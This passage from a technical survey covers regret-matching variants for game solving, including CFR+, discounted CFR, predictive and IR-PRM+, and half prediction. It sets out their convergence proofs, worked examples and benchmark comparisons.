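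RM+ does have a stronger guarantee for the regret over any stretch of rounds ending at T. Each round raises q(a) by at least r_t(a), so the regret for action a over such a stretch is at most q_T(a), which is at most Δ√(|A|·T). Regret matching has no such guarantee, and in the example its regret over the last 1,000 rounds is 1,000.

### Weighting later strategies more

CFR+ runs RM+ at every information set and makes two further changes to CFR: the players update in turn, and the average strategy gives iteration t a weight of t. The first half of the run therefore makes up only a quarter of the average.

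The guarantee for stretches of rounds is exactly what linear averaging needs. The weighted regret Σ t·r_t(a) equals the sum of the regrets over the stretches from round s to round T, for s = 1, 2, …, T, because round t belongs to t of these stretches. Each of them contributes at most Δ√(|A|·T). Dividing the sum by the total weight, T(T+1)/2, gives

weighted average regret ≤ 2Δ√|A| / √T

This is twice the original bound. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) proves a version of the bound for any non-decreasing weights. Equal weights always give the smallest bound, and weights of t² give one about three times as large. In the paper's experiments, however, CFR+ converged faster with t² than with t.

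Linear averaging can fail with plain regret matching. In the two-action example, the linearly weighted regret of plain regret matching is about 1/2 per round after 2,000 rounds, and longer blocks of rounds would not reduce it.

### Players who update in turn

Under alternation, the first player updates from x_t to x_{t+1} against the opponent's strategy y_t, and the second player then updates against x_{t+1} instead of x_t. This is usually faster, but the Nash gap may no longer equal the sum of the players' average regrets. That equality requires the two players' payoffs to cancel, and they may not cancel when the players calculate them from different pairs of strategies.

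Tammelin and colleagues overlooked this in their original proof for CFR+. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm found the gap and gave a counterexample. Two players each choose 0 or 1, and the first player wins 1 from the second if both choose 1. Both alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The first player's regrets come from the rounds as played, in which the choices always match, so that player averages 1/2, the same as always choosing 1 would earn. The second player's regrets come from comparing each choice with the first player's next one. Those two choices are never both 1, so the second player loses nothing in that comparison. Neither player has any regret, but each chooses 1 half the time on average, and from those average strategies each could gain 1/4 by switching, so the Nash gap stays at 1/2.

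Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018), in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates*, repaired the proof by calculating what alternation adds. If u(x, y) is the first player's payoff, the gap of the average strategies is

first player's regret + second player's regret − (1/T)·Σ [u(x_{t+1}, y_t) − u(x_t, y_t)]

with both regrets averaged over the rounds. The last term is the first player's average improvement from updating. In the counterexample it is −1/2, because the player keeps abandoning 1 just when it wins.

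Regret matching and RM+ never make such a move. Burch and colleagues prove this one action at a time, but the right angle from the earlier proof gives a shorter argument. Let v and v′ be the vectors of positive stored regrets before and after an update, r the new regret vector, and s′ the sum of the entries of v′. Against the payoffs just seen, the new strategy earns more than the old one by

(1/s′)·Σ v′(a)·r(a) = (1/s′)·Σ (v′(a) − v(a))·r(a)

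The two sides are equal because v is perpendicular to r. An action's stored regret rises only if the action's payoff was higher than the learner's, and falls only if it was lower. Every term on the right is therefore zero or positive.

In an extensive-form game, the same reasoning applies first to a player's last decisions and then to earlier ones, so no update makes the player's whole strategy worse against the opponent's current one. The improvement term can only reduce the gap, and the bound for CFR+ holds again:

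Nash gap ≤ 2Δ·N·√|A| / √T

Here N is the total number of information sets for both players. In Kuhn poker, this bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.02 after 46 million iterations, compared with 11.5 million for plain CFR.

### Discounting early mistakes

RM+ still gives every round the same weight in its regrets, so one costly mistake can affect play for a long time. Brown and Sandholm give an example with three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first round the learner plays each action with equal probability and loses about 333,333 on average. The first two actions then have regrets of about 333,333 and 333,334, and the learner plays them almost equally often.

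The difference between these two regrets grows by only 1 per round. The length of the regret vector barely changes from its initial value of about 471,405, because each round adds a short vector perpendicular to the current one. The first action therefore stops being played only when the second action's regret equals the whole length, which takes 471,407 iterations according to Brown and Sandholm.

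Linear CFR gives iteration t a weight of t in the regrets as well as in the average. The difference in the example then grows by t in round t, and the learner settles on the best action after 970 iterations. The bound follows from the data-dependent version of the original one, because the method is ordinary regret matching with the payoffs of round t multiplied by t. The weighted regret is at most

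Δ√|A|·√(1² + 2² + … + T²)

Dividing by the total weight gives about (2/√3)·Δ√|A|/√T, which is 15 percent more than for plain CFR.

Discounted CFR treats positive and negative regrets differently. After iteration t it multiplies positive regrets by t^α/(t^α + 1), negative regrets by t^β/(t^β + 1), and all earlier contributions to the average strategy by (t/(t + 1))^γ. Brown and Sandholm recommend α = 3/2, β = 0 and γ = 2. Negative regrets then halve in every iteration and never fall below −2Δ, so a neglected action can recover quickly, almost as under RM+. The average strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium with

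ε = 6Δ·N·(√|A| + 1/√T) / √T

For large T, this is six times the corresponding bound for plain CFR.

In tests on four endgames of no-limit hold'em and a small version of goofspiel, discounted CFR was never worse than CFR+ and was usually two to three times faster. Linear CFR did best in the endgames with a small pot, where a player could lose up to $20,000 competing for an initial pot of $500. It did poorly in goofspiel, which probably has no such disastrous moves. Adding RM+'s resets to linear CFR made it slower than either linear CFR or CFR+ in the games tested, although the combination has the same theoretical bound as linear CFR.

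Sampling also changes which variant is best. The resets and linear averaging of CFR+ don't speed up Monte Carlo CFR, but discounting in the style of linear CFR does.

### Predicting the next regrets

Predictive RM+ came from a new way of looking at Blackwell's theorem. Farina (2021) explains this view step by step in *Predictive regret matching and regret matching+*. In each round, an imaginary second learner picks a vector θ_t with no negative entries and earns θ_t·r_t. The original learner plays its actions in proportion to the entries of θ_t.

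This makes θ_t perpendicular to r_t, so the second learner always earns zero. A fixed vector with a 1 for action a and zeros elsewhere would have earned R_T(a). The second learner's regret against that vector therefore equals the original learner's regret for action a, so any good rule for choosing θ_t also gives a good rule for choosing actions.

Two standard methods of online optimization lead to familiar results:

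- Follow-the-regularized-leader picks the vector that would have earned the most so far, minus a penalty for its squared length. The solution is proportional to the positive cumulative regrets, which gives regret matching.
- Online mirror descent starts from the previous vector, takes a step along r_t and sets negative entries to zero. This gives RM+.

Both methods have a step size η, but it only rescales θ_t and doesn't affect the probabilities. Their general regret bound, 1/(2η) + η·Σ‖r_t‖², therefore holds for every η. Its smallest value is √(2·Σ‖r_t‖²), which is √2 times the bound from the direct proof.

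Both methods also have predictive versions, which use a guess m_t of the next regret vector. Predictive RM+ plays action a with probability proportional to

max(q_{t−1}(a) + m_t(a), 0)

After each round, predictive RM+ updates q with the actual regrets, as RM+ does. The usual prediction for the next regret vector is the last one. If the stored values in q are 2 and 1 and the last regrets were −1 and 1, RM+ plays the two actions with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Predictive RM+ adds the last regrets again, gets 1 and 2, and plays the actions with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3.

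The bound now depends on how good the guesses are:

external regret ≤ √(2·Σ‖r_t − m_t‖²)

Farina states the bound using only the errors in the predicted payoffs. This is not quite correct, because regrets also depend on the learner's own changing strategy. Suppose two actions always pay 1 and 0, and the learner predicts these payoffs perfectly. It plays the first action in round 1. In round 2 the predicted regrets are 0 and −1, so no action has a positive value, and the rule allows any strategy. If the learner played both actions with equal probability, its regret would be 1/2, although every payoff prediction was correct. The bound holds if it uses the errors in the predicted regrets instead.

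If successive regret vectors are similar, using the last one to predict the next makes total regret grow much more slowly than √T. But an adversary can make every prediction wrong. Each entry of r_t − r_{t−1} can be as large as 2Δ, so the worst-case bound on average regret is 2√2·Δ√|A|/√T, almost three times the original bound.

Self-play can also produce poor predictions. Zhang and colleagues give a game with three actions per player in which the gap appears to fall only about as fast as 1/√T when both players use predictive RM+ and update simultaneously. One player's regret vector shrinks, so that player's strategy swings widely and the opponent can't predict the next payoffs.

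Alternation is often ten to a hundred times faster than simultaneous updates, and seeing the opponent's latest strategy is not enough to reproduce this speedup. A popular explanation had been that alternation works like a perfect prediction, because the second player sees the first player's new strategy before updating. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* tested this in October 2026 on a family of games with two actions per player, using two methods that gave the second player the same new information. Alternating RM+ added the resulting regrets to the stored values, while the predictive method used them for one strategy and then discarded them. The predictive method's gap was 5 to 154 times larger, with a median of 29.

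### Bounds compared with benchmarks

The table compares the worst-case bounds for large T. The last column is the square of the factor before it.

| Method | Bound relative to plain CFR | Iterations needed for the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| CFR+ with equal weights | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CFR | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| CFR+ with weights t | 2 | 4 |
| Predictive CFR+ with equal weights and simultaneous updates | 2.8 | 8 |
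| CFR+ with weights t² | 3 | 9 |
| Discounted CFR | 6 | 36 |

All of these bounds shrink as 1/√T, and their constants are a poor guide to speed in practice. Discounted CFR has the largest constant but is usually faster than CFR+. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm introduced predictive RM+ in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (2020) and tested it within CFR on 18 games. It was much faster than CFR+, linear CFR and discounted CFR in every game except two of the poker games, sometimes by a factor of more than a hundred.

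The most recent large comparison, by Nguyen and colleagues in November 2026, covers six solvers and 15 games, all with alternating updates. Three of the solvers add the last regret vector as a prediction, multiplied by 1, 1/2 or 1/3. Two use discounting, and one of those also uses prediction. The sixth prevents the regret vector from getting shorter. Nguyen and colleagues recorded when each solver reached an exploitability of 10^−3, 10^−6 and 10^−9, which gave 33 usable comparisons. The table counts how often each solver came first or in the top three, including ties.

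| Solver | First by iterations | Top three by iterations | First by running time | Top three by running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half prediction | 10 | 28 | 14 | 30 |
| One-third prediction | 10 | 22 | 10 | 24 |
| Full prediction (predictive CFR+) | 3 | 19 | 5 | 21 |
| Discounting with prediction | 6 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| Non-shrinking regret vector | 2 | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Discounting with resets | 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

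Half prediction needed fewer iterations than full prediction in 20 of the 33 comparisons, more in 6, and about the same number in 7. In a pursuit-evasion game, full prediction took 66 times as many iterations as half prediction to reach 10^−6, but in a version of Battleship it took 0.4 times as many.

The totals give a lot of weight to small games. Kuhn poker, with 12 information sets, accounts for three of the 33 comparisons, as many as the three no-limit hold'em endgames combined. The largest endgame has about 6.7 million information sets. Discounting with resets had the fewest top-three places overall but was the fastest method on the hold'em endgames, so someone building a poker solver might reasonably choose it.

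The averaging scheme in these experiments also favours later iterations much more heavily than CFR+ does. Towards the end of a run, its weights grow roughly as the 25th power of the iteration number. For RM+, such weights would make the worst-case bound about 26 times larger than equal weights would. In practice, this average was usually far less exploitable than the equally weighted one.

Obscuro, the program for Fog of War chess, also computes equilibria using full prediction with alternating updates. Each learner's regret still has a bound of order √T, but nobody has proved that the method converges to an equilibrium in general, even in matrix games. The repair for CFR+ doesn't apply, because an update with prediction can make a strategy worse against the opponent's current one. An action whose latest payoff was higher than the learner's can still lose probability if the previous round's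 prediction had raised the action's value by more than the difference.

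## Can regret matching in self-play converge faster than 1/√T?

Small changes to regret matching give a 1/T rate in two-player zero-sum matrix games. At this rate, making the Nash gap ten times smaller takes ten times as many rounds, instead of a hundred times as many at 1/√T. Predictive RM+ has not been proven to reach this rate, and on one small game it appears to converge more slowly. For extensive-form games, the proofs so far require an extra condition on the equilibrium.

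### What changes when the opponent also learns

The lower bound of order 1/√T for adversarial payoffs comes from payoffs set by coin tosses, which no learner can predict. In self-play, the row player's payoffs are My_t, so they change from one round to the next only if the column player's strategy changes. If both strategies change slowly, each round's payoffs are a good prediction of the next round's.

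Other methods have used this for two decades. Zhang and colleagues mention Nemirovski's mirror-prox method of 2004 and Nesterov's excessive gap technique of 2005, both of which reduce the gap at a rate of 1/T. No method that weights all rounds equally can improve on this rate in the worst case. But mirror-prox and the excessive gap technique need a step size that suits the payoffs, and in large games they are slower in practice than the regret-matching family.

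Poor worst-case regret against an adversary does not rule out low regret in self-play, and fictitious play is an example. An adversary can make its regret grow in proportion to T. But Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, prove that an optimistic version, which counts the latest payoffs twice, keeps the players' combined regret below a constant in self-play. Their proof covers games with two actions per player and a single equilibrium in which both players mix. Alternating fictitious play, in which the players take turns, does not achieve this. In matching pennies, its regret grows at least as fast as √T from almost every starting point they consider.

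### Regret bounded by variation in payoffs

Proofs of the 1/T rate usually rely on a type of bound that Syrgkanis and co-authors formulated in 2015:

external regret ≤ α + β·Σ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖² − γ·Σ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖²

Here u_t is the learner's payoff vector, x_t is its strategy, and α, β and γ are positive constants. The regret can be large only if the payoffs vary a lot, and the last term lowers the bound whenever the learner changes its strategy.

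In self-play, u_t − u_{t−1} equals M(y_t − y_{t−1}), so the variation in the row player's payoffs comes from changes in the column player's strategy. If we add the two players' regret bounds, the changes in each player's strategy appear in one positive term and one negative term. If γ is large enough compared with β, the negative terms cancel the positive ones, so the combined regret is at most 2α and the Nash gap of the average strategies is at most 2α/T.

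For the usual predictive gradient methods, β is the step size η, and γ is proportional to 1/η. The terms cancel if η is small compared with one over the size of the payoffs. A learner that doesn't know the scale of the payoffs can't choose η in advance, so this argument did not apply directly to regret matching.

### How a short regret vector makes play unstable

Regret matching chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive stored regrets, so the same change in regrets can shift the probabilities more when the stored regrets are small. If two actions each have a stored regret of 10, regrets of 1 and −1 in the next round change the probabilities from 50–50 to 55–45. If each has a stored regret of 1, the same round changes the probabilities to 100–0.

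Under regret matching and RM+, the vector of positive stored regrets never gets shorter. With prediction, it can get shorter because the new regrets are orthogonal to the predicted vector that the learner used for its strategy, not to the stored vector.

Suppose a learner has stored regrets of 2 and 1, a vector of length 2.24. The last payoffs were 0 and 2, which led to regrets of −1 and 1. The next payoffs are 0 and 1.5, so the prediction is nearly right. The table shows what four rules do.

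| Rule | Strategy | Stored regrets afterwards | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM+ | 2/3, 1/3 | 1.50, 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Predictive RM+ | 1/3, 2/3 | 1.00, 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Half prediction | 1/2, 1/2 | 1.25, 1.75 | 2.15 |
| IR-PRM+ | 1/3, 2/3 | 1.33, 1.83 | 2.27 |

Predictive RM+ gets higher utility than RM+ in this round, but its regret vector shrinks. If this happens many times, the learner's strategy starts to change abruptly between rounds.

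This seems to happen in the three-action game mentioned earlier, on which predictive RM+ converges slowly. Farina and co-authors published it in 2023. The entries are the row player's payoffs:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the row player plays the rows with probabilities 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6, the column player plays the columns with probabilities 1/3, 5/12 and 1/4, and the value of the game is 1/4. When Zhang and colleagues ran predictive RM+ on this game, the player whose regret vector shrank even had negative total regret. They measured the slow rate of about 1/√T but did not prove that it continues forever.

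Farina and co-authors also designed a smoothed version of predictive RM+ with a proven rate of 1/T. It prevents the jumps, but it has a parameter to tune and converges more slowly in practice.

### Keeping the regret vector from shrinking

Zhang and colleagues solved the problem with a different correction, which needs no parameter. Their rule, IR-PRM+ (increasing-regret predictive RM+), starts from the stored regrets q and a prediction m of the next payoffs. It forms the vector

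w(a) = q(a) + m(a) − γ

where γ is now a number that the rule subtracts from every entry. The rule chooses γ so that the positive part of w, written w⁺, is exactly as long as q. The learner then plays in proportion to w⁺.

In the example, q is (2, 1) and m is (0, 2), so q + m is (2, 3). Subtracting 1 from both entries gives (1, 2), which has the same length as (2, 1). Zhang and colleagues explain the shift as the result of feeding the prediction to RM+ in infinitely many tiny steps. Each step is at a right angle to the current vector, so the vector turns without changing length.

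Once the real payoffs u arrive, the rule updates the stored regrets as RM+ does, but adds the same extra amount c to every action:

q′(a) = max(q(a) + r(a) + c, 0), with c = p·m − γ

where p is the strategy and r is the instantaneous regret vector. In the example, c is 4/3 − 1 = 1/3, which is the difference between the last row of the table and the row for predictive RM+.

The amount c is never negative. Multiplying each entry of w − q by the same entry of w⁺ and adding up the results gives c·s on one side, where s is the sum of the entries of w⁺. On the other side is ‖w⁺‖² − w⁺·q. Since w⁺ and q have the same length, this is half the squared distance between them, so

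c = ‖w⁺ − q‖² / (2s)

The more the prediction changes the learner's strategy, the larger c is.

The stored regrets therefore overstate every action's true regret by at least the sum of all the c's. The length of q grows only through errors in the prediction, because the part of the update that follows the prediction leaves the length unchanged. Let g_t be the instantaneous regret vector calculated from the prediction errors u_t − m_t instead of the payoffs. The usual right-angle argument then gives

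external regret ≤ √(Σ‖g_t‖²) − Σ c_t

The positive term measures how unpredictable the payoffs were, and the negative term measures how far the learner moved. The bound therefore has the same structure as the one by Syrgkanis and co-authors. It has no step size and scales with the payoffs.

### From the regret bound to a rate of 1/T

To make the terms cancel in self-play, Zhang and colleagues have both players first calculate the strategies x̃_t and ỹ_t that their stored regrets imply without any prediction. Each player then uses the payoffs against the opponent's tentative strategy as the prediction when choosing the actual strategy, x_t or y_t. This is an extra-gradient step, and the resulting method, IREG-PRM+, evaluates the game twice per round.

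The row player's prediction error is now M(y_t − ỹ_t), so it depends only on how far the prediction moved the column player's strategy. The column player's regret bound contains a negative term for this same movement.

Li and Huang turn this into a short proof. Let L be the sum of the final lengths of the two regret vectors, and let D be the sum over all rounds of the squared distances between tentative and actual strategies.

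- Prediction errors are the only source of growth, so L² is at most a constant plus a multiple of D.
- The combined regret in a zero-sum game is never negative, so the negative terms in the two bounds can't exceed L. This makes D at most a multiple of L.

Together, these facts imply that L² is at most a constant plus a multiple of L, so L is bounded. Each player's regret then stays below a constant however long they play, and the gap of the average strategies is at most a constant divided by T.

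The second step requires that the regret vectors never shrink. For a given movement of the strategy, c is proportional to the length of the vector, so the negative terms would become negligible if the vector could become arbitrarily short.

The constant can be large. In the game by Farina and co-authors, the regret vectors have lengths of 1/3 and 2 after the first round. With these values, Li and Huang's explicit upper bound on the gap is about 9,300/T. The ordinary bound for regret matching in this game is about 17/√T, which is smaller for the first 300,000 rounds. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the constant can depend only moderately on the number of actions.

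The same argument shows that the best iterate among the first T rounds has a Nash gap of order 1/√T. Since D stays below a constant, in at least one of those rounds the prediction moved the strategies by no more than a constant over √T. If a prediction hardly changes a strategy, no action can have a much higher predicted payoff than the strategy itself, because that action would have gained probability. A program has to measure the gap as it runs to identify the best iterate.

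This last step depends on resetting negative regrets to zero. Without the resets, an action with a very negative regret can stay at probability zero even when its predicted payoff is high. The average strategies still converge at a rate of 1/T, but the proof for the best iterate no longer works.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the idea to ordinary gradient ascent. Their method, AdOGD, sets its step size according to the prediction errors so far, and they prove the same rates for it. In their tests, it performed about as well as IREG-PRM+ in most games. They conclude that much of regret matching's speed comes from adapting its step size to the payoffs.

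### One payoff evaluation per round

In practice, solvers usually reuse the last payoffs as the prediction, which avoids the second evaluation. The prediction error is then M(y_t − y_{t−1}), the change in payoffs caused by the opponent's whole movement since the last round. After round t − 1, the new regrets move the opponent from y_{t−1} to the tentative strategy ỹ_t, and the prediction then moves it to y_t. The negative terms c_t cover only the movement from ỹ_t to y_t.

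Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, show that the regret vector's growth limits how much it can turn. New regrets are at a right angle to the vector that determines the current strategy, so they can turn it only by making it longer. This means the vector has almost stopped turning once it has almost stopped growing. Turning it by 45 degrees, for example, makes it at least 41 percent longer.

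Growth in one player's vector causes growth in the other's, because each player's movement causes the other's prediction errors. Sullins and Kash prove that the strength of this effect is inversely proportional to the product of the two vectors' lengths. Once the product is large enough, growth in one vector causes only a fraction as much growth in the other, and both lengths stay bounded.

With simultaneous updates, this gives the same rates as IREG-PRM+, 1/T for the average and 1/√T for the best iterate, with half as many evaluations per round. Sullins and Kash also prove these rates for alternating updates, which earlier work on IR-PRM+ had not covered.

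### Half prediction and taking turns

Nguyen and colleagues showed in November 2026 that half prediction is enough under alternation. This simpler rule, which did well in their benchmarks, doesn't have to find γ in every round.

Its regret vector can shrink, as in the table, where the squared length falls from 5 to about 4.63. The proof therefore tracks the squared length minus half the squared length of the last change in the stored regrets. In the example, this quantity rises from 4 to about 4.06. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it never falls, and they use it where the proof for IR-PRM+ uses the length.

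The proof also needs a different measure of regret. When the players take turns, the column player's strategy y_t is played against both x_t and x_{t+1}. Alternating regret counts the row player's payoff from both strategies and compares the total with the payoff from playing the best fixed action twice against each y_t. With this measure, the two players' payoffs cancel again, apart from a term that does not grow with T.

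With half prediction, alternating regret satisfies the kind of bound that Syrgkanis et al. used, and the average strategies converge at a rate of 1/T. The best iterate converges at 1/√T.

One half is the only multiplier for which this bound holds on every payoff sequence. For larger multipliers, Nguyen and colleagues construct payoffs that shrink by a constant factor from one block of rounds to the next, while the learner's strategy repeats the same swings. The payoffs soon barely change, but the learner's total movement grows without limit. For smaller multipliers, they construct payoffs whose squared changes sum to only about log T, while alternating regret grows like √T.

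These sequences do not come from self-play, so they don't rule out a rate of 1/T for other multipliers. In numerical tests of self-play, Nguyen and colleagues found three games, one each for multipliers of 0.0001, 0.01 and 1/3, in which the rate was about 1/√T over a billion iterations. Half prediction reached 1/T in the same games. They had to search for the 1/3 game, which has 177,702 actions per player. One-third prediction did well in their benchmarks, so such slow cases may be rare in practice.

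Theory and measurement also differ for full prediction under alternation. In another game with three actions per player, both regret vectors shrank, but the gap of the average strategies still fell roughly as 1/T.

### Do the current strategies converge?

A program that can use the current strategies doesn't need to store an average, which takes as much memory as the strategy itself. Averaging is also why Deep CFR needs a second network. The current strategies can be much closer to equilibrium than the average, because the average includes early mistakes.

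There is no guarantee here for the standard rules. Nguyen and colleagues report that Cai and co-authors (2025) ran predictive RM+ on a game with three actions per player. In these numerical experiments, the current strategies seemed never to converge under simultaneous updates but appeared to converge under alternating updates.

Nguyen and colleagues prove such a difference for half prediction. Their game is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that loses 4 to rock and 3 to paper or scissors. Both players start by playing all four actions with equal probability. After the first simultaneous update, they play rock with probability 2/5 and paper and scissors with probability 3/10 each, and they never use the fourth action again. It serves only to move them away from the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, where they would otherwise have started and stayed.

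From there, the current strategies under simultaneous half prediction do not converge. Their gap eventually stays above any value less than 1/√3, or about 0.58. If the players take turns, their current strategies converge to playing each of the three original moves with probability 1/3. The average strategies converge in both cases, because half prediction has a regret bound of order √T for any sequence of payoffs.

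Sullins and Kash prove that the gap of the current strategies approaches zero for IR-PRM+ with either type of update. In a game with many equilibria, this still allows the strategies to drift slowly from one to another. Nguyen and colleagues rule out such drift for IR-PRM+ and half prediction under alternation, and Li and Huang adapt that argument to IREG-PRM+.

The convergence proof for IREG-PRM+ uses the sum a·q_x + b·q_y, where (a, b) is any equilibrium and q_x and q_y are the players' regret vectors. This sum never falls and is bounded, so it has a limit. If the strategies repeatedly come close to (a, b), the limit must be the largest value that the vectors' lengths allow. The sum can approach that value only if the directions of q_x and q_y approach those of a and b, so the strategies converge to (a, b).

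#### Linear convergence

In experiments, the gap of the current strategies often shrinks by a constant factor per round. This linear convergence is far faster than 1/T in the long run. Zhang and colleagues observed it for most of the methods they tested, including IREG-PRM+, but could not explain it.

Li and Huang explained it for matrix games. As the regret vectors approach their final lengths, the effective step size η approaches 1/√(c₁c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the sums of the entries of the two final regret vectors. Near the equilibrium, IREG-PRM+ then behaves like an extra-gradient method with a fixed step size.

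Their theorem has two conditions. The game must have only one equilibrium, which is true of almost all payoff matrices. The second condition concerns the matrix B, which contains the payoffs of the actions used at equilibrium minus the value of the game. Its singular values σ measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions, and η times the largest of them must be below 1. The error then shrinks by a factor per round that is arbitrarily close to the largest value of

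√(1 − s²(1 − s²)), with s = ησ

over all nonzero singular values.

If s is 0.7 for every singular value, the error falls to a tenth in 16 rounds. A single direction with s = 0.1 raises that number to about 460. The rate therefore depends heavily on the game, and the theorem does not give the number of rounds before this phase begins.

Li and Huang tested the theory on 216 random games. They could determine the limit numerically in 184 of them, and all 184 satisfied the step-size condition. The median ratio of predicted to measured rates was 1.000.

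The condition can fail in specially built games. Li and Huang describe a family of games with three actions in which perfect symmetry between two actions leads the learner to a limit that violates the condition. Such a limit is unstable. When they disturbed the symmetry slightly in 240 runs, every run moved away from that limit and settled at one that satisfied the condition.

These results are for algorithms that evaluate payoffs twice per round. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) extends them to IR-PRM+, which evaluates payoffs once per round. The largest value of s must now be below 1/√3 (about 0.58) for simultaneous updates and below 2/3 for alternating updates. At best, the error is multiplied by 1/√2 each round, so it falls to a tenth in about seven rounds. The best possible factor for IREG-PRM+ is √3/2, and the same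 reduction takes about 16 rounds.

In tests on 240 random games, 16 runs with alternating updates settled at points between the two thresholds. When Li and Huang restarted the method from such points, it moved away under simultaneous updates and converged under alternating ones, as the theory predicts.

Another approach changes the game instead of the learning rule. In *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a term to the payoffs that pulls each player towards a reference strategy, and they update that reference over time. Earlier versions of this method were very sensitive to parameters that had to be tuned by hand. Ren and colleagues adjust these parameters automatically.

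### How far the results reach in extensive-form games

CFR runs a separate learner at every information set, so the argument for two players has to work for many learners at once. In a matrix game, the argument relies on the players' combined regret never being negative. For CFR, Zhang and colleagues instead use a weighted sum of the regrets at all information sets, which is also never negative. They pick an equilibrium and weight the regret at each information set by the probability that the player's own equilibrium moves lead there.

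An information set that the player's equilibrium strategy avoids has zero weight and drops out of the sum. The proof then doesn't limit how much the strategy there changes, even though those changes can affect the payoffs at other information sets. Zhang and colleagues therefore require a full-reach equilibrium, in which each player's own moves lead to each of that player's information sets with positive probability. The program doesn't need this equilibrium or its weights as input.

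Kuhn poker satisfies the condition. The second player acts only once, so they have no earlier action that could rule out a decision. The first player acts a second time only after checking, and one of their optimal strategies is to check with every card. Under that strategy, all the weights are 1.

Larger poker games probably don't have a full-reach equilibrium. A good player folds the weakest hands immediately in many situations, so never reaches the later decisions with those cards. Even when such an equilibrium exists, the constant in the bound depends on the inverse of the smallest weight, so a decision reached once in a million hands can make the guarantee very weak.

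The table lists what the proofs cover. "Full reach" means that the result requires a full-reach equilibrium.

| Method | Updates | 1/T for the average in matrix games | 1/T for the average in extensive-form games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive RM+ | either | not proved | not proved |
| IREG-PRM+ | simultaneous | proved | proved with full reach |
| IR-PRM+ with the last payoffs | either | proved | proved with full reach |
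| Half-prediction RM+ | alternating | proved | not proved |

The best-iterate rate of 1/√T holds in the same cases as the 1/T rate. Sullins and Kash also prove that, under the full-reach condition, the gap of the current strategies approaches zero in extensive-form games. Ren and colleagues state a convergence result for their method's current strategies in such games, but give no rate.

The theorems on linear convergence cover only matrix games. Zhang and colleagues observed what looks like linear convergence in Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and other small extensive-form games, but nobody has yet explained why it occurs in these games.

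Mirror-prox and similar methods converge at a rate of 1/T without the full-reach condition, because they treat a player's strategy for the whole game as a single point, as Gordon's algorithms did.
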